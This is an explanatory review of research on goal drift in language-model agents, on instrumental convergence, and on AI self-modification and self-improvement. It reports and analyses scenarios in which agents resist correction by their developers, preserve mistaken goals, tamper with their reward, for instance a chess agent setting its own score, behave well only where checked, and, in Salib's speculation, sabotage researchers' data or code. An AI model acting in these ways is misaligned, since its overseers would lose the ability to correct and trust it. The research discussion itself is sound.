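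The researchers had trained these models with weight decay, which is closely related to L2 regularisation, so keeping the parameters small did not fully protect the models. But leading language models are far larger than the ones tested, and the trend may not continue at that size. Developers can also follow what Dohare and colleagues describe as the usual practice, freezing a network before release and later training a new one from scratch on old and new data together. This avoids both kinds of damage, but it is very expensive, and the released system can't learn from changes in the meantime.

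### Goal drift in a simulated trading fund

A language-model agent with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour during a task, because it reads a growing record of what has happened, including its own earlier actions. This can lead to goal drift even if the agent never deliberately modifies itself.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated investment fund. An agent managed the fund's shares and received a goal at the start, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months of trading, it saw new prices and used tools to buy and sell. Some shares suited the goal of low emissions and others a competing goal of high profit, so its trades showed which goal it was following. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and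 GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each experiment.

The main drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent invests in line with its goal when it is under pressure to do otherwise. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell shares that no longer suit its goal.

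In one experiment, an agent was assigned a goal of either low emissions or profit. It then worked for 30 steps while news reports and emails from investors argued for the other goal, without directly telling it to switch. When the assigned goal was stated only briefly, all four models drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. An instruction to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

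In another experiment, this instruction was not enough. The agent had to make a profit first, as a means to its final goal of reducing emissions, and switch to that goal when the fund reached a certain value. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers measured drift over the next 10. All the models drifted more after longer first phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, and more when emails also argued for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old shares. The other models also drifted more by failing to act than by acting.

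Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. To test whether the agents had lost track of an instruction far back in the record, they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length. The agents then drifted much less in almost every case. Next, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

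This resembles the way an imitator's errors compound, since each action becomes part of the record that influences the next one. It also explains why a clear instruction worked in the first experiment but not in the second. Repeating past actions is enough for an agent that has pursued one goal from the start, but an agent that has to switch goals must act differently than it has before.

### Drift inherited from another agent

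*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents' goal was profit, but messages urged them to reduce emissions. All the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

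The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the newer model continue for 10 more steps. The instruction to maximise profit was still at the top of the record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

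Taking over from a longer record that included a change of goal was even harder. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 steps, then continued for 10 more after its goal changed to profit, before other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the shares GPT-4o mini had already bought.

Menon and colleagues count keeping the old shares as drift, because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget, including the value of shares it already held. But when they left this requirement out of an earlier test, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

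A model's own record can have a similar effect. In one test, the researchers let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instruction to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Persisting in the old goal meant failing to follow the new instruction. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

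Resistance to drift was also hard to predict from a simpler test. When a user's message directly contradicted the original instruction, both GPT-5 models followed the original instruction in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it had been among the models most prone to inherit drift. The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most models recovered completely from GPT-4o mini's record. That task required only sorting a queue, which may have made the right action easier to find.

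### From hours of testing to years of use

Some of the most alarming figures about long deployments come from simulated rather than real agents. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift in groups of cooperating agents would reduce their success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%. Both this projection and the paper's finding that drift accelerates come from 847 simulated workflows, and the periods of 3 to 18 months it mentions are simulated time. The figures may be useful as hypotheses, but they do not measure how often deployed agents drift.

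The trading experiments used real models, and 64 steps represent 16 years of trading, but the record is only about as long as a novel. The tools, the two goals and the kinds of pressure stayed the same, whereas an agent in a real fund would encounter new laws and new managers. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that agents can already produce millions of tokens on problems that take a human expert an hour, and they advise against using their tests to compare future models.

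The number of runs also limits what these experiments can establish. If an agent never drifts in 10 independent runs, its true rate of drift could still be as high as 26% per run, at 95% confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through its purchases in any of 240 runs, which lowers the upper limit to about 1.2% if we treat the runs as equivalent. At that rate, an agent that started a similar task every day would still have about a 99% chance of drifting at least once in a year.

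More runs of the same length would lower the limit, but they would not show what happens later in a longer run. The simulated walking robot improved for 3 million steps before it collapsed, so an experiment that stopped there would have shown only improvement. Short experiments can establish that a kind of failure exists and compare remedies for it, but they can't establish that a yearly risk is low, let alone that it will keep falling fast enough for the sum of the yearly risks to stay finite.

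Developers can regularly restart an agent with an empty record, which makes a long deployment more like the short runs they have tested. This should remove drift that comes from the record, since the parameters haven't changed. But an agent that manages a fund for years needs to know what it bought and why, so it has to receive some account of the past. If its predecessor had drifted, that account could pass the drift on, as GPT-4o mini's record did. Testing a single agent from a clean start would miss this, so developers also need to test handovers between agents.

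## Would an advanced agent guard against its own failure under change?

So far, developers have protected a system from changing conditions by varying its training, renewing its proxy or testing how one agent hands over to another. Some writers expect capable agents to take on much of this work themselves. An agent whose goal is to have parcels delivered in ten years' time has a reason to keep working properly until then, and the same is true for almost any other goal that far ahead.

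Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent cares about outcomes far in the future.
2. It knows that training fitted it to a narrower range of conditions than it will meet.
3. Protection against new conditions would help with most of the goals it might have.
4. The protection is worth its cost.
5. The agent is able to protect itself.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) derives similar tendencies for a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has reasons to harden its body, keep copies of its data in several places and guard its goal against tampering. Bostrom argues more cautiously that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, and that it could spend extra resources on backup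 systems and defences.

Both writers therefore hold that protection helps with many goals, though Bostrom limits the argument for survival to goals that reach into the future. But the threats they discuss are mostly external, such as damage, theft and manipulation. The claim that an agent would treat its own narrow training as a threat extends their argument. Omohundro comes closest in *AGI-08 Talk*, where he expects self-improving systems to want to understand themselves and to look for every vulnerability they might have.

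### Goals that reach far enough ahead

Some goals give an agent no reason to prepare for anything. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its mind or stockpiling resources first would be irrational, because that would delay the milk.

A limited goal doesn't always limit an agent's precautions, though. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to recount them, since each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. The agent has reason to keep checking only if doing so uses up nothing it cares about. The agent fetching milk cares about time, and every precaution takes time.

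Other agents might care about the distant future but give it little weight. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, a loss in 100 years counts only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, as much as the same loss today. Such an agent would give up at most about six parcels today to save 1,000 parcels a century from now.

An agent that discounts the future might still prepare. Bostrom points out, in a discussion of space colonisation, that discounting reduces the weight of future spending as well as future benefits. The agent can therefore plan to spend resources on protection in year 99, when the loss is only a year away. This plan fails if the protection takes decades to build, or if the change comes early and without warning. Many changes also come soon enough to matter even to a short-sighted agent. For example, a robot trained in August has a reason to prepare for ice if it cares about what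 happens in January.

The premise also assumes that the agent has goals. Thorstad (2024) notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that many arguments of this kind treat AI systems as optimising goals, which may not describe them accurately. A system that is a collection of habits could still have a habit of checking its battery, but it wouldn't work out precautions against a new danger.

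### Knowing where its training ends

A language model can explain distribution shift because its training text discusses the subject. An agent built on such a model can therefore infer that its training covered only part of the world, but it will find it much harder to identify which of its learned behaviors will fail.

Suppose the robot's records, all from summer, show that when it was 95% confident a road was safe, it was right 95% of the time. On black ice, which looks like wet asphalt to its camera, the robot will still be 95% confident. It can't tell from new pictures alone that the right answers have changed, a limit that also applies to the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

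The agent could instead count its surprises. If three changes in its first five years each made some habit fail, it can expect more such changes without knowing what they will be. That is enough to justify a general precaution, such as carrying a spare battery. But this estimate also relies on the past, and an agent that has had no surprises in five years will expect few in the future. To find out whether the agent is appropriately cautious, the company would have to test its predictions in unfamiliar conditions, for example by asking the robot to estimate its chance of success before each delivery in a new city.

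A more capable agent might look for its weaknesses by inspecting its own workings. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that present AIs understand their own parameters no better than people understand their neurons, but they expect this to change eventually. Until it does, an agent has to infer its weaknesses largely from its behaviour, as its developers do, and with much the same blind spots.

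### Whether most goals call for protection

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical argument that resources help with most goals. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. It follows whichever plan leads to the final state with the highest value of

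U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Suppose U₁ is constant, which means that the agent doesn't care what happens in region 1. Suppose also that it could build solar panels there that repay all the energy they cost and go on to produce more. Adding the panels can't make the agent's plan worse, because extra energy only gives it more choices elsewhere. If the best plan needs that energy, the agent will build the panels, even if people live in region 1.

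This supports stockpiling in general, but it gives little support to the claim about unforeseen change, because the agent in the model already knows how every region will respond to every action.

Gallow reaches a more limited conclusion by supposing that an ideally rational agent, Sia, gets her desires at random. Her desires assign a number D(W) to each way the world could turn out, W. The random draw favours no outcome over any other, and the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. If P_A(W) is the probability of W when she chooses act A, then the expected utility of A is

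Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

summed over all the possible outcomes. Between any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them keeps her alive or brings her resources.

But Gallow finds some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²). This factor is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.1 for an act that could lead to any of 100 results with equal probability. Averaging 100 random values usually gives a middling number, so the act with the certain result is more likely to be either the best or the worst available.

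Sia also tends to keep her options open. Suppose a different prize is available on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. She will wait on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite, which has a 10% chance. A similar effect makes her likely to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She keeps her desires if the best of the three possible outcomes is one of the two that involve keeping them. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of this is two-thirds.

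Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. An agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk its life. Suppose Sia can make a safe choice that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. She will probably play, because more of the possible sequences of choices begin with playing.

These results give mixed support to the claim that an agent would prepare for new conditions. Keeping options open is a large part of preparing for the unknown. But Gallow points out that improving its own mind seems to leave more to chance, since the agent can't tell in advance what it will choose afterwards. An agent that prefers certainty might therefore try to prevent change instead of learning to cope with it. For example, a robot that drives badly around trams could avoid failures either by learning to handle trams or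 by persuading the council not to build any.

The two models differ largely in what the agent can care about. Gallow allows Sia to care about every detail of the world, including which act she performs, so her random desires might favour a flat battery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cares only about how each region ends up, so it never minds having more resources. Gallow defends his assumption with the example of an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize anything.

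However, training doesn't draw goals at random from everything an agent could want, and Gallow assumes that goals are random only for the sake of argument. The delivery robot might end up seeking lockers, yellow objects or high customer ratings, and a working battery and an accurate map would help with each. So the case that an agent would guard against its own failure may well be stronger for the goals that training tends to produce than for random ones. But this claim about training needs evidence from trained systems rather than a theorem about all possible goals.

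Thorstad separates three claims: that something would help an agent achieve many goals, that the agent would pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He argues that theorems such as the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not adequately support the third claim.

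Self-protection doesn't require anything so extreme. A robot that carries a spare battery guards against failure without threatening anyone, so this part of the criticism weakens arguments for catastrophe more than it weakens the argument considered here. Two of Thorstad's other objections apply more directly. He points out that theorems which assume nothing about an agent's designers can't be used to predict what will happen when designers use their judgement. For example, the company could train its robot to call for help in strange conditions and leave the precautions to people.

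He also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which people model an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent reasons against doing so. Similarly, an agent clever enough to foresee its own failures might also see that its designers would consider its goal a mistake, though it might not care.

### The cost of protection and the pressure from rivals

Bostrom notes that an agent has no general reason to seek knowledge it can't use. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best decision. In the standard model this value is never negative, but the time and resources needed to get the information may outweigh it.

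Suppose the robot comes to a shiny stretch of road. Crossing is worth 10 points if the road is merely wet and −40 if it is icy, and a detour is worth 4. If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance of ice, crossing is worth 0 on average, so it takes the detour. A slow brake test that showed whether the road was icy would let it cross 80% of the time and take the detour otherwise, for an average of 8.8 points. The test is worth 4.8 points, the difference between that average and the 4 points from the detour.

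If the robot estimates the chance of ice at only 1%, crossing is worth 9.5 points, and the test would raise this by just 0.44, to 9.94. If running the test deducts one point, a robot that relies on its summer experience will skip it, even if the true chance of ice is 20%. An agent can weigh its precautions perfectly and still take too few if its estimate of the risk is out of date.

An agent that expects stable conditions may have a reason to give up its ability to adapt. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. This works well as long as the animal never has to move again. Omohundro expects efficient agents to shift resources between uses until adding a little more to any one of them would do the same amount of good. Such an agent would keep reserves against change, but only as much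 as its own estimate of the risk seemed to justify.

Competition can make it hard for an agent to keep reserves, even well-judged ones. Suppose 100 bold agents invest everything they have and grow by 10% a year, while 100 cautious agents keep reserves and grow by 8%. Each bold agent has a 1% chance each year of meeting conditions that destroy it, while the cautious agents survive everything. After 30 years, about 74 bold agents are left, and each is about 1.7 times as large as a cautious one. A company that chose its supplier by size or recent growth would choose a bold agent.

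As with the ground-nesting birds, the later outcome depends on whether the bold agents fail together. If their failures are independent and the survivors can divide into new agents, the bold group grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.99 each year, or about 8.9%. It keeps gaining on the cautious group even though each bold agent is almost certain to fail eventually. If a single change destroys all the bold agents, the cautious ones can take over, provided they are still operating.

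Unlike birds, the agents could foresee this. A cautious agent might imitate its rivals for a while, or agree with them on a minimum level of reserves. Bostrom expects an agent with no serious rivals to have different incentives, and thinks strategic considerations among powerful agents may qualify the instrumental convergence thesis in ways nobody fully understands. Competition therefore doesn't refute the argument that an individual agent has a reason to protect itself, but it does mean the agents in use ten years from now may not be the ones that acted on that reason.

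### What an agent must know in order to adapt

An agent may have every reason to protect itself but lack the knowledge to do so. Suppose the robot's winter recordings show that salted roads are often icy, because the council salts roads where it expects ice. A robot that treats salt as a sign of ice will do well until the council salts every road. It will then move slowly along roads that are safer than before. To adapt, it needs to know that the forecast leads the council to spread salt and that salt melts ice.

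*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned causal relations of this kind if it can cope with a wide enough range of shifts. The paper represents the environment as a **causal Bayesian network**, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. A shift is an intervention that changes some variables from outside, such as forcing the temperature below zero, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret, δ, is again its shortfall from the best possible score, measured in the shifted conditions.

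By the theorem, if an agent's regret is low under all these shifts, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model's errors shrink to zero as δ does. The result holds regardless of how developers built or trained the agent, and it covers all environments that meet its assumptions except finely tuned ones.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose braking early costs the robot 1 point and prevents a slide on ice that would cost 10, so it should brake early whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. An experimenter ices the road with probability q, otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the robot the value of q. If the robot starts to brake early when q reaches 6.25%, it must be treating the natural chance of ice as 4%, because

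0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.04 = 0.1

The experimenter then repeats the test after cooling the air below freezing. If the switching point moves, the robot is treating cold as a cause of ice. If putting up an ice-warning sign doesn't move the switching point, the robot isn't treating the sign as a cause. The proof recovers the whole diagram in a similar way, using many mixtures of interventions.

The theorem gives a requirement for adapting well, but it doesn't imply that agents will meet it. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn the causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify it. The robot can't in general tell from records of how often salt and ice occur together which affects the other. It would need further assumptions, or data from cases where someone had changed either the salt or the ice.

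The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent without this knowledge still needs whatever an agent with it needs, so the requirement is hard to escape. But the theorem doesn't cover noticing the change, which is the robot's main difficulty on black ice. It also doesn't cover every kind of change. A city's first trams, for example, add something new to the environment, which is hard to describe as an intervention on existing variables. And an agent that copes with only some shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.

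The proof applies to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a picture. Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend it, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on decisions that do affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for long tasks. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given situation has a given result. The agent's choices then reveal an estimate of P with an error of at most

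√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this limits the error to about 0.075 for a result that occurs half the time. For a result that occurs 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the result can happen. Rare events are often the ones a long-lived agent most needs to know about.

This result also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, so it supports the claim that competent planners have a model of their world, but not that the model will still hold after a shift. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing definite about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can therefore do its job perfectly without learning what it would need to prepare for the future.

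### Ways an agent could protect itself

An agent that knew enough could begin by gathering more information. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes a planning method in which the agent keeps probabilities for the versions of the environment it might be in and for its situation within each one. Suppose the robot thinks icy and wet conditions are equally likely, and that it slips in 80% of gentle brake tests on ice and 10% on wet roads. One slip raises the probability of ice to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. However, this updating can't favour a possibility the robot's model leaves out.

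**Reserves and options** help even when the agent can't tell what is coming. A delivery robot with a spare battery and two routes to every address can handle many problems that nobody has predicted. But maintaining reserves takes resources even when nothing goes wrong, and they may be the wrong kind, since a spare battery doesn't help if a city bans delivery robots.

**Copies** protect an agent against local damage, so Omohundro expects agents to spread theirs over many places. As with the company's robots, varied copies would be safer than identical ones when conditions change, though copies with different skills may also come to have different goals. Omohundro argues that an agent would still want to preserve itself because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. The same reasoning might lead it to prefer exact copies, which give the least protection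 against changing conditions.

An agent can also act **cautiously in unfamiliar conditions**, by slowing down, asking a person or choosing steps that it can reverse. This has little downside if unfamiliar conditions are rare and the agent recognises them. It is less useful where no action is safe by default. For example, stopping is dangerous for a robot that is crossing a tram line.

### Whose goal the protection serves

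These precautions don't depend on whether the agent has the right goal. Suppose two robots scored equally well in training, but one's goal is to put parcels in lockers and the other's is to put them in yellow containers. The same precautions would help each robot achieve its own goal.

| Precaution | Robot that seeks lockers | Robot that seeks yellow containers |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Learns what lockers look like in each city | Learns where each city puts its yellow skips |
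| Keeping reserves | Reaches the lockers during a power cut | Reaches the skips during a power cut |
| Making copies | Keeps parcels moving when one robot breaks down | Keeps skips filling when one robot breaks down |
| Acting cautiously | Asks before using a strange locker | Uses lockers whenever staff might be checking |

This happens because, as Richens and Everitt also prove, a causal model of an environment is enough to find the best policy for any objective that depends on the same variables, with no additional data. So the knowledge that lets a robot adapt to a new city is equally useful whether its objective is to fill lockers or skips.

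Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it chooses the best policy under every possible shift, but such an agent may still lack the intended goal. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. If the wind gauge jams at zero and a robustly capable AI learns of the fault, it will infer the wind from the other instruments, whether it has learned to report its own beliefs or to predict its evaluators' verdict. Training could not separate these same two goals in the model that judged code.

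An agent therefore has reason to protect its skills and its current goal, even if its designers intended a different one. Bostrom regards goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goal, as in a sense more fundamental than survival. Gallow's random agent is also biased towards keeping its goal. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

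If agents do protect their goals, a wrong goal may last much longer. Suppose that each year a skip-filling robot has a 10% chance of breaking down for good under new conditions and a 20% chance that the company notices and corrects the problem. Its yearly chance of stopping is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, so on average it fills skips for about 3.6 years. If the robot protects itself well enough to cut both chances to a tenth of what they were, the average rises to about 34 years.

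Most of that increase comes from resisting correction. If the robot guards against breakdown but the company's chance of correcting it stays at 20%, the average is only 4.8 years. Designers therefore have good reason to want an agent that prepares for ice and power cuts, as long as it doesn't also resist correction. Unfortunately, the agent can have as much reason to guard against a company that may change its goal as against a flat battery.

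### Whether AIs would repair their own flaws

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that its goal was mistaken and correct it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two earlier writers who argue that capable systems would tend to become ethical. Waser's reason is that cooperation and trade are useful for most goals, and Hall likewise expects powerful AIs to behave ethically to gain from trade.

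In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent cooperates only while it gains more from cooperating than it could by force or other means. Bostrom similarly warns that it might be possible to arrange matters so that an agent with a strange goal can best achieve it by acting morally, but that its behaviour would change as soon as harming people served the goal better. Such cooperation is another example of behaviour fitted to particular conditions. A robot might deliver parcels correctly for years because the company can switch it off, then stop when the company no longer can.

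Another argument is that some people become kinder as they grow wiser, so an AI might too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. People who resolve their inner conflicts in favour of kindness draw on human motives that an AI may lack. An AI would fix whatever counted as a flaw by its own standards at the time, and that might include something its designers valued. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

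This reply is persuasive for an AI that starts out indifferent to people, but it is less clear that AIs will start that way. Thorstad points to evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and says further argument is needed to show that more advanced ones would lack moral understanding or motivation. An AI with both good and bad motives might use the good ones to correct the bad ones, or the reverse, and intelligence alone doesn't determine which.

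It is more reasonable to expect AIs to repair their skills and factual beliefs than their goals. A robot that misjudges ice will do badly whether its goal is to fill lockers or skips, so it has a reason to correct the error once it finds it. It has a reason to correct its goal only if something it already cares about counts against that goal. Suppose it had learned to want whatever the company meant by "deliver". When it found out that the company had never meant skips, it would treat its past behaviour as a mistake and change it without being forced.

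Developers could try to train a robot to have this kind of goal, but training might instead produce one that seeks the company's approval. That robot would look for flaws in its own behaviour only where someone was likely to check.

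## Keeping a goal intact through self-improvement and new knowledge

An agent has to change itself to repair its own skills, and doing so may also change its goal. If a delivery robot trained on dry summer roads never changes, it will brake on ice as it did on those roads. If it retrains itself on winter streets, the new version may drive well on ice but aim to take the parcels somewhere else. Before retraining, the robot has to use its current goal and knowledge to decide whether to trust the new version.

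### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro argued that agents would preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in the model, an agent chooses what to do in the world and which goal it will have at the next step. The three kinds differ in how they calculate the value of a plan.

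- A **hedonistic** agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present goal and predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose the robot's goal gives each day a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of parcels that reach their customers. The robot expects to score 0.8 a day, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. It can keep this goal or replace it with one that scores every day as 1, whatever happens. Either way it will finish today's round. With the new goal it would have no reason to deliver anything after that, so we assume it parks permanently. A constant daily score of s is worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s, in total.

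| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic robot gives itself the highest score under the new goal. The ignorant robot assumes that the deliveries will continue whether or not it changes its goal, so it could replace the goal by accident. Only the realistic robot foresees that it would stop delivering after today if it changed its goal, and counts this as a loss.

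Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its score permanently to 1. The agent then has nothing left to do except stop anyone from reversing the change. They consider this the most worrying failure, because an agent that cares only about its own survival could be hard to stop.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves a result about realistic agents, which predict how modifying themselves would change their later actions and judge the outcome by their current goal. If such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. The designers don't need to penalise self-modification, so the agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

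The proof assumes the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, and the model leaves out changes that others make to the agent. The result also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations. A realistic chess agent would keep the goal of winning but might alter the chess program to report a win.

The theorem's implications for self-improvement are also limited. An agent that already chooses optimally has no mistakes to correct, so it can gain nothing from becoming wiser. Real agents would want to improve because they are not optimal, and they may also be wrong about how a modification will affect their goals.

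### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) argues that this uncertainty would make many capable AIs hesitate to improve themselves. People have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals. Salib points out that an AI would have the same reason to fear its own successor, whether it built a separate system or retrained itself.

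An AI may be able to copy the objective that its developers wrote, but training may have given it a different goal. Salib imagines an AI that developers trained to make paperclips and that came to value bending metal into the right shape. This AI trains a successor on the same paperclip objective. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending and comes to value casting. It meets the developers' objective better than the first AI did, but it fails at the first AI's goal and uses up metal. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

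How much this risk should deter an AI from building a successor depends on how much the AI could gain. If a successor would achieve five times as much as the AI itself when it shared the AI's goal, and nothing when it didn't, building it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a shared goal was above 20%. If the successor would achieve only twice as much, the chance would have to be above 50%. Salib gives reasons to think the chance is low but doesn't estimate it.

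Salib expects AIs to become able to recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and to improve themselves before they can reliably give a successor their own goals. Recognising the danger requires only some awareness of one's goals and of how a successor's might differ, whereas improving AI also requires advanced research skills. Building a capable AI with the right goal is harder still, because few of the ways to build a capable AI give it that goal. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs get to decide, which would give people time to solve the problem first. If giving a successor the right goal were easier than improving AI, AIs could improve themselves without hesitation, but people would probably have solved the same problem by then.

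The prediction holds only if AIs act on the danger as well as recognise it. Salib himself observes that people understand the risks of powerful AI but keep developing it.

### Replies to Salib

Critics reply that many improvements, such as faster processors, better maps of the world or additional copies, need not affect an agent's goal. Salib accepts that better hardware is lower-risk. But he suggests that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster might itself change an AI's priorities. Copies could also become competitors. If a robot's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible itself, an exact copy will try to deliver the same parcels. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for what that system does.

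The point about speed is still a strong objection. A robot with a 10% faster processor will probably make much the same choices slightly sooner, and 36 such improvements would make it about 31 times as fast. An AI could therefore gain a great deal without any single step looking dangerous.

An AI could also make small changes, test each one and restore a backup if its goal had shifted. Salib, posting as petersalib in an online discussion of his essay, answers that a successor with a changed goal would not want to restore the old version. The AI could avoid this problem by keeping the old version in control while testing the successor in isolation. But it would then have the same difficulty as human developers, because a successor may behave well in every test and pursue a different goal in new conditions.

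Another reply is that some goals are easier to pass on than others. An AI that wants to maximise one precisely defined number may find it easier to check that a successor shares its goal than an AI that cares about many things people value would. The AIs with simple goals might then improve themselves first, while those with more humane goals held back. This would make Salib's argument much less reassuring. However, it is unclear whether training produces goals that are simple enough to check, since even a goal that is short to state, such as "bend metal", could correspond to a very complicated pattern in a network's parameters.

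An AI might also learn to inspect itself better than people can, since it could run many experiments on its own copies. But Salib expects it to have much the same difficulty interpreting parameters as human researchers do. If it succeeded, it would have solved the problem of building more capable successors aligned to itself, which elifland and niplav describe in *Successor alignment*. That would help people only if the AI already had a goal they wanted it to have.

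Finally, rivals may pressure an AI into improving itself despite the risk to its goal. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 2% chance of going ahead, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The others then have less to lose by going ahead too, since they may be replaced even if they hold back. An AI that expects a 50% chance of being replaced by a system with a different goal should accept the fivefold improvement whenever the chance that the improved system shares its goal is above 10%. Without the threat of replacement, the threshold would be 20%.

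Salib thinks AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to show one another their code. He adds that they might even stop people from building more powerful systems, by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their programs, which could save people from a dangerous superintelligence. But an AI that sabotaged its developers' work would already be out of their control, whatever its reason.

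### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent could try to remove the uncertainty by building only successors that it can prove are safe. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it will keep it through any change they choose to make to themselves. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a research proposal on the subject, tiling is closely related to the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

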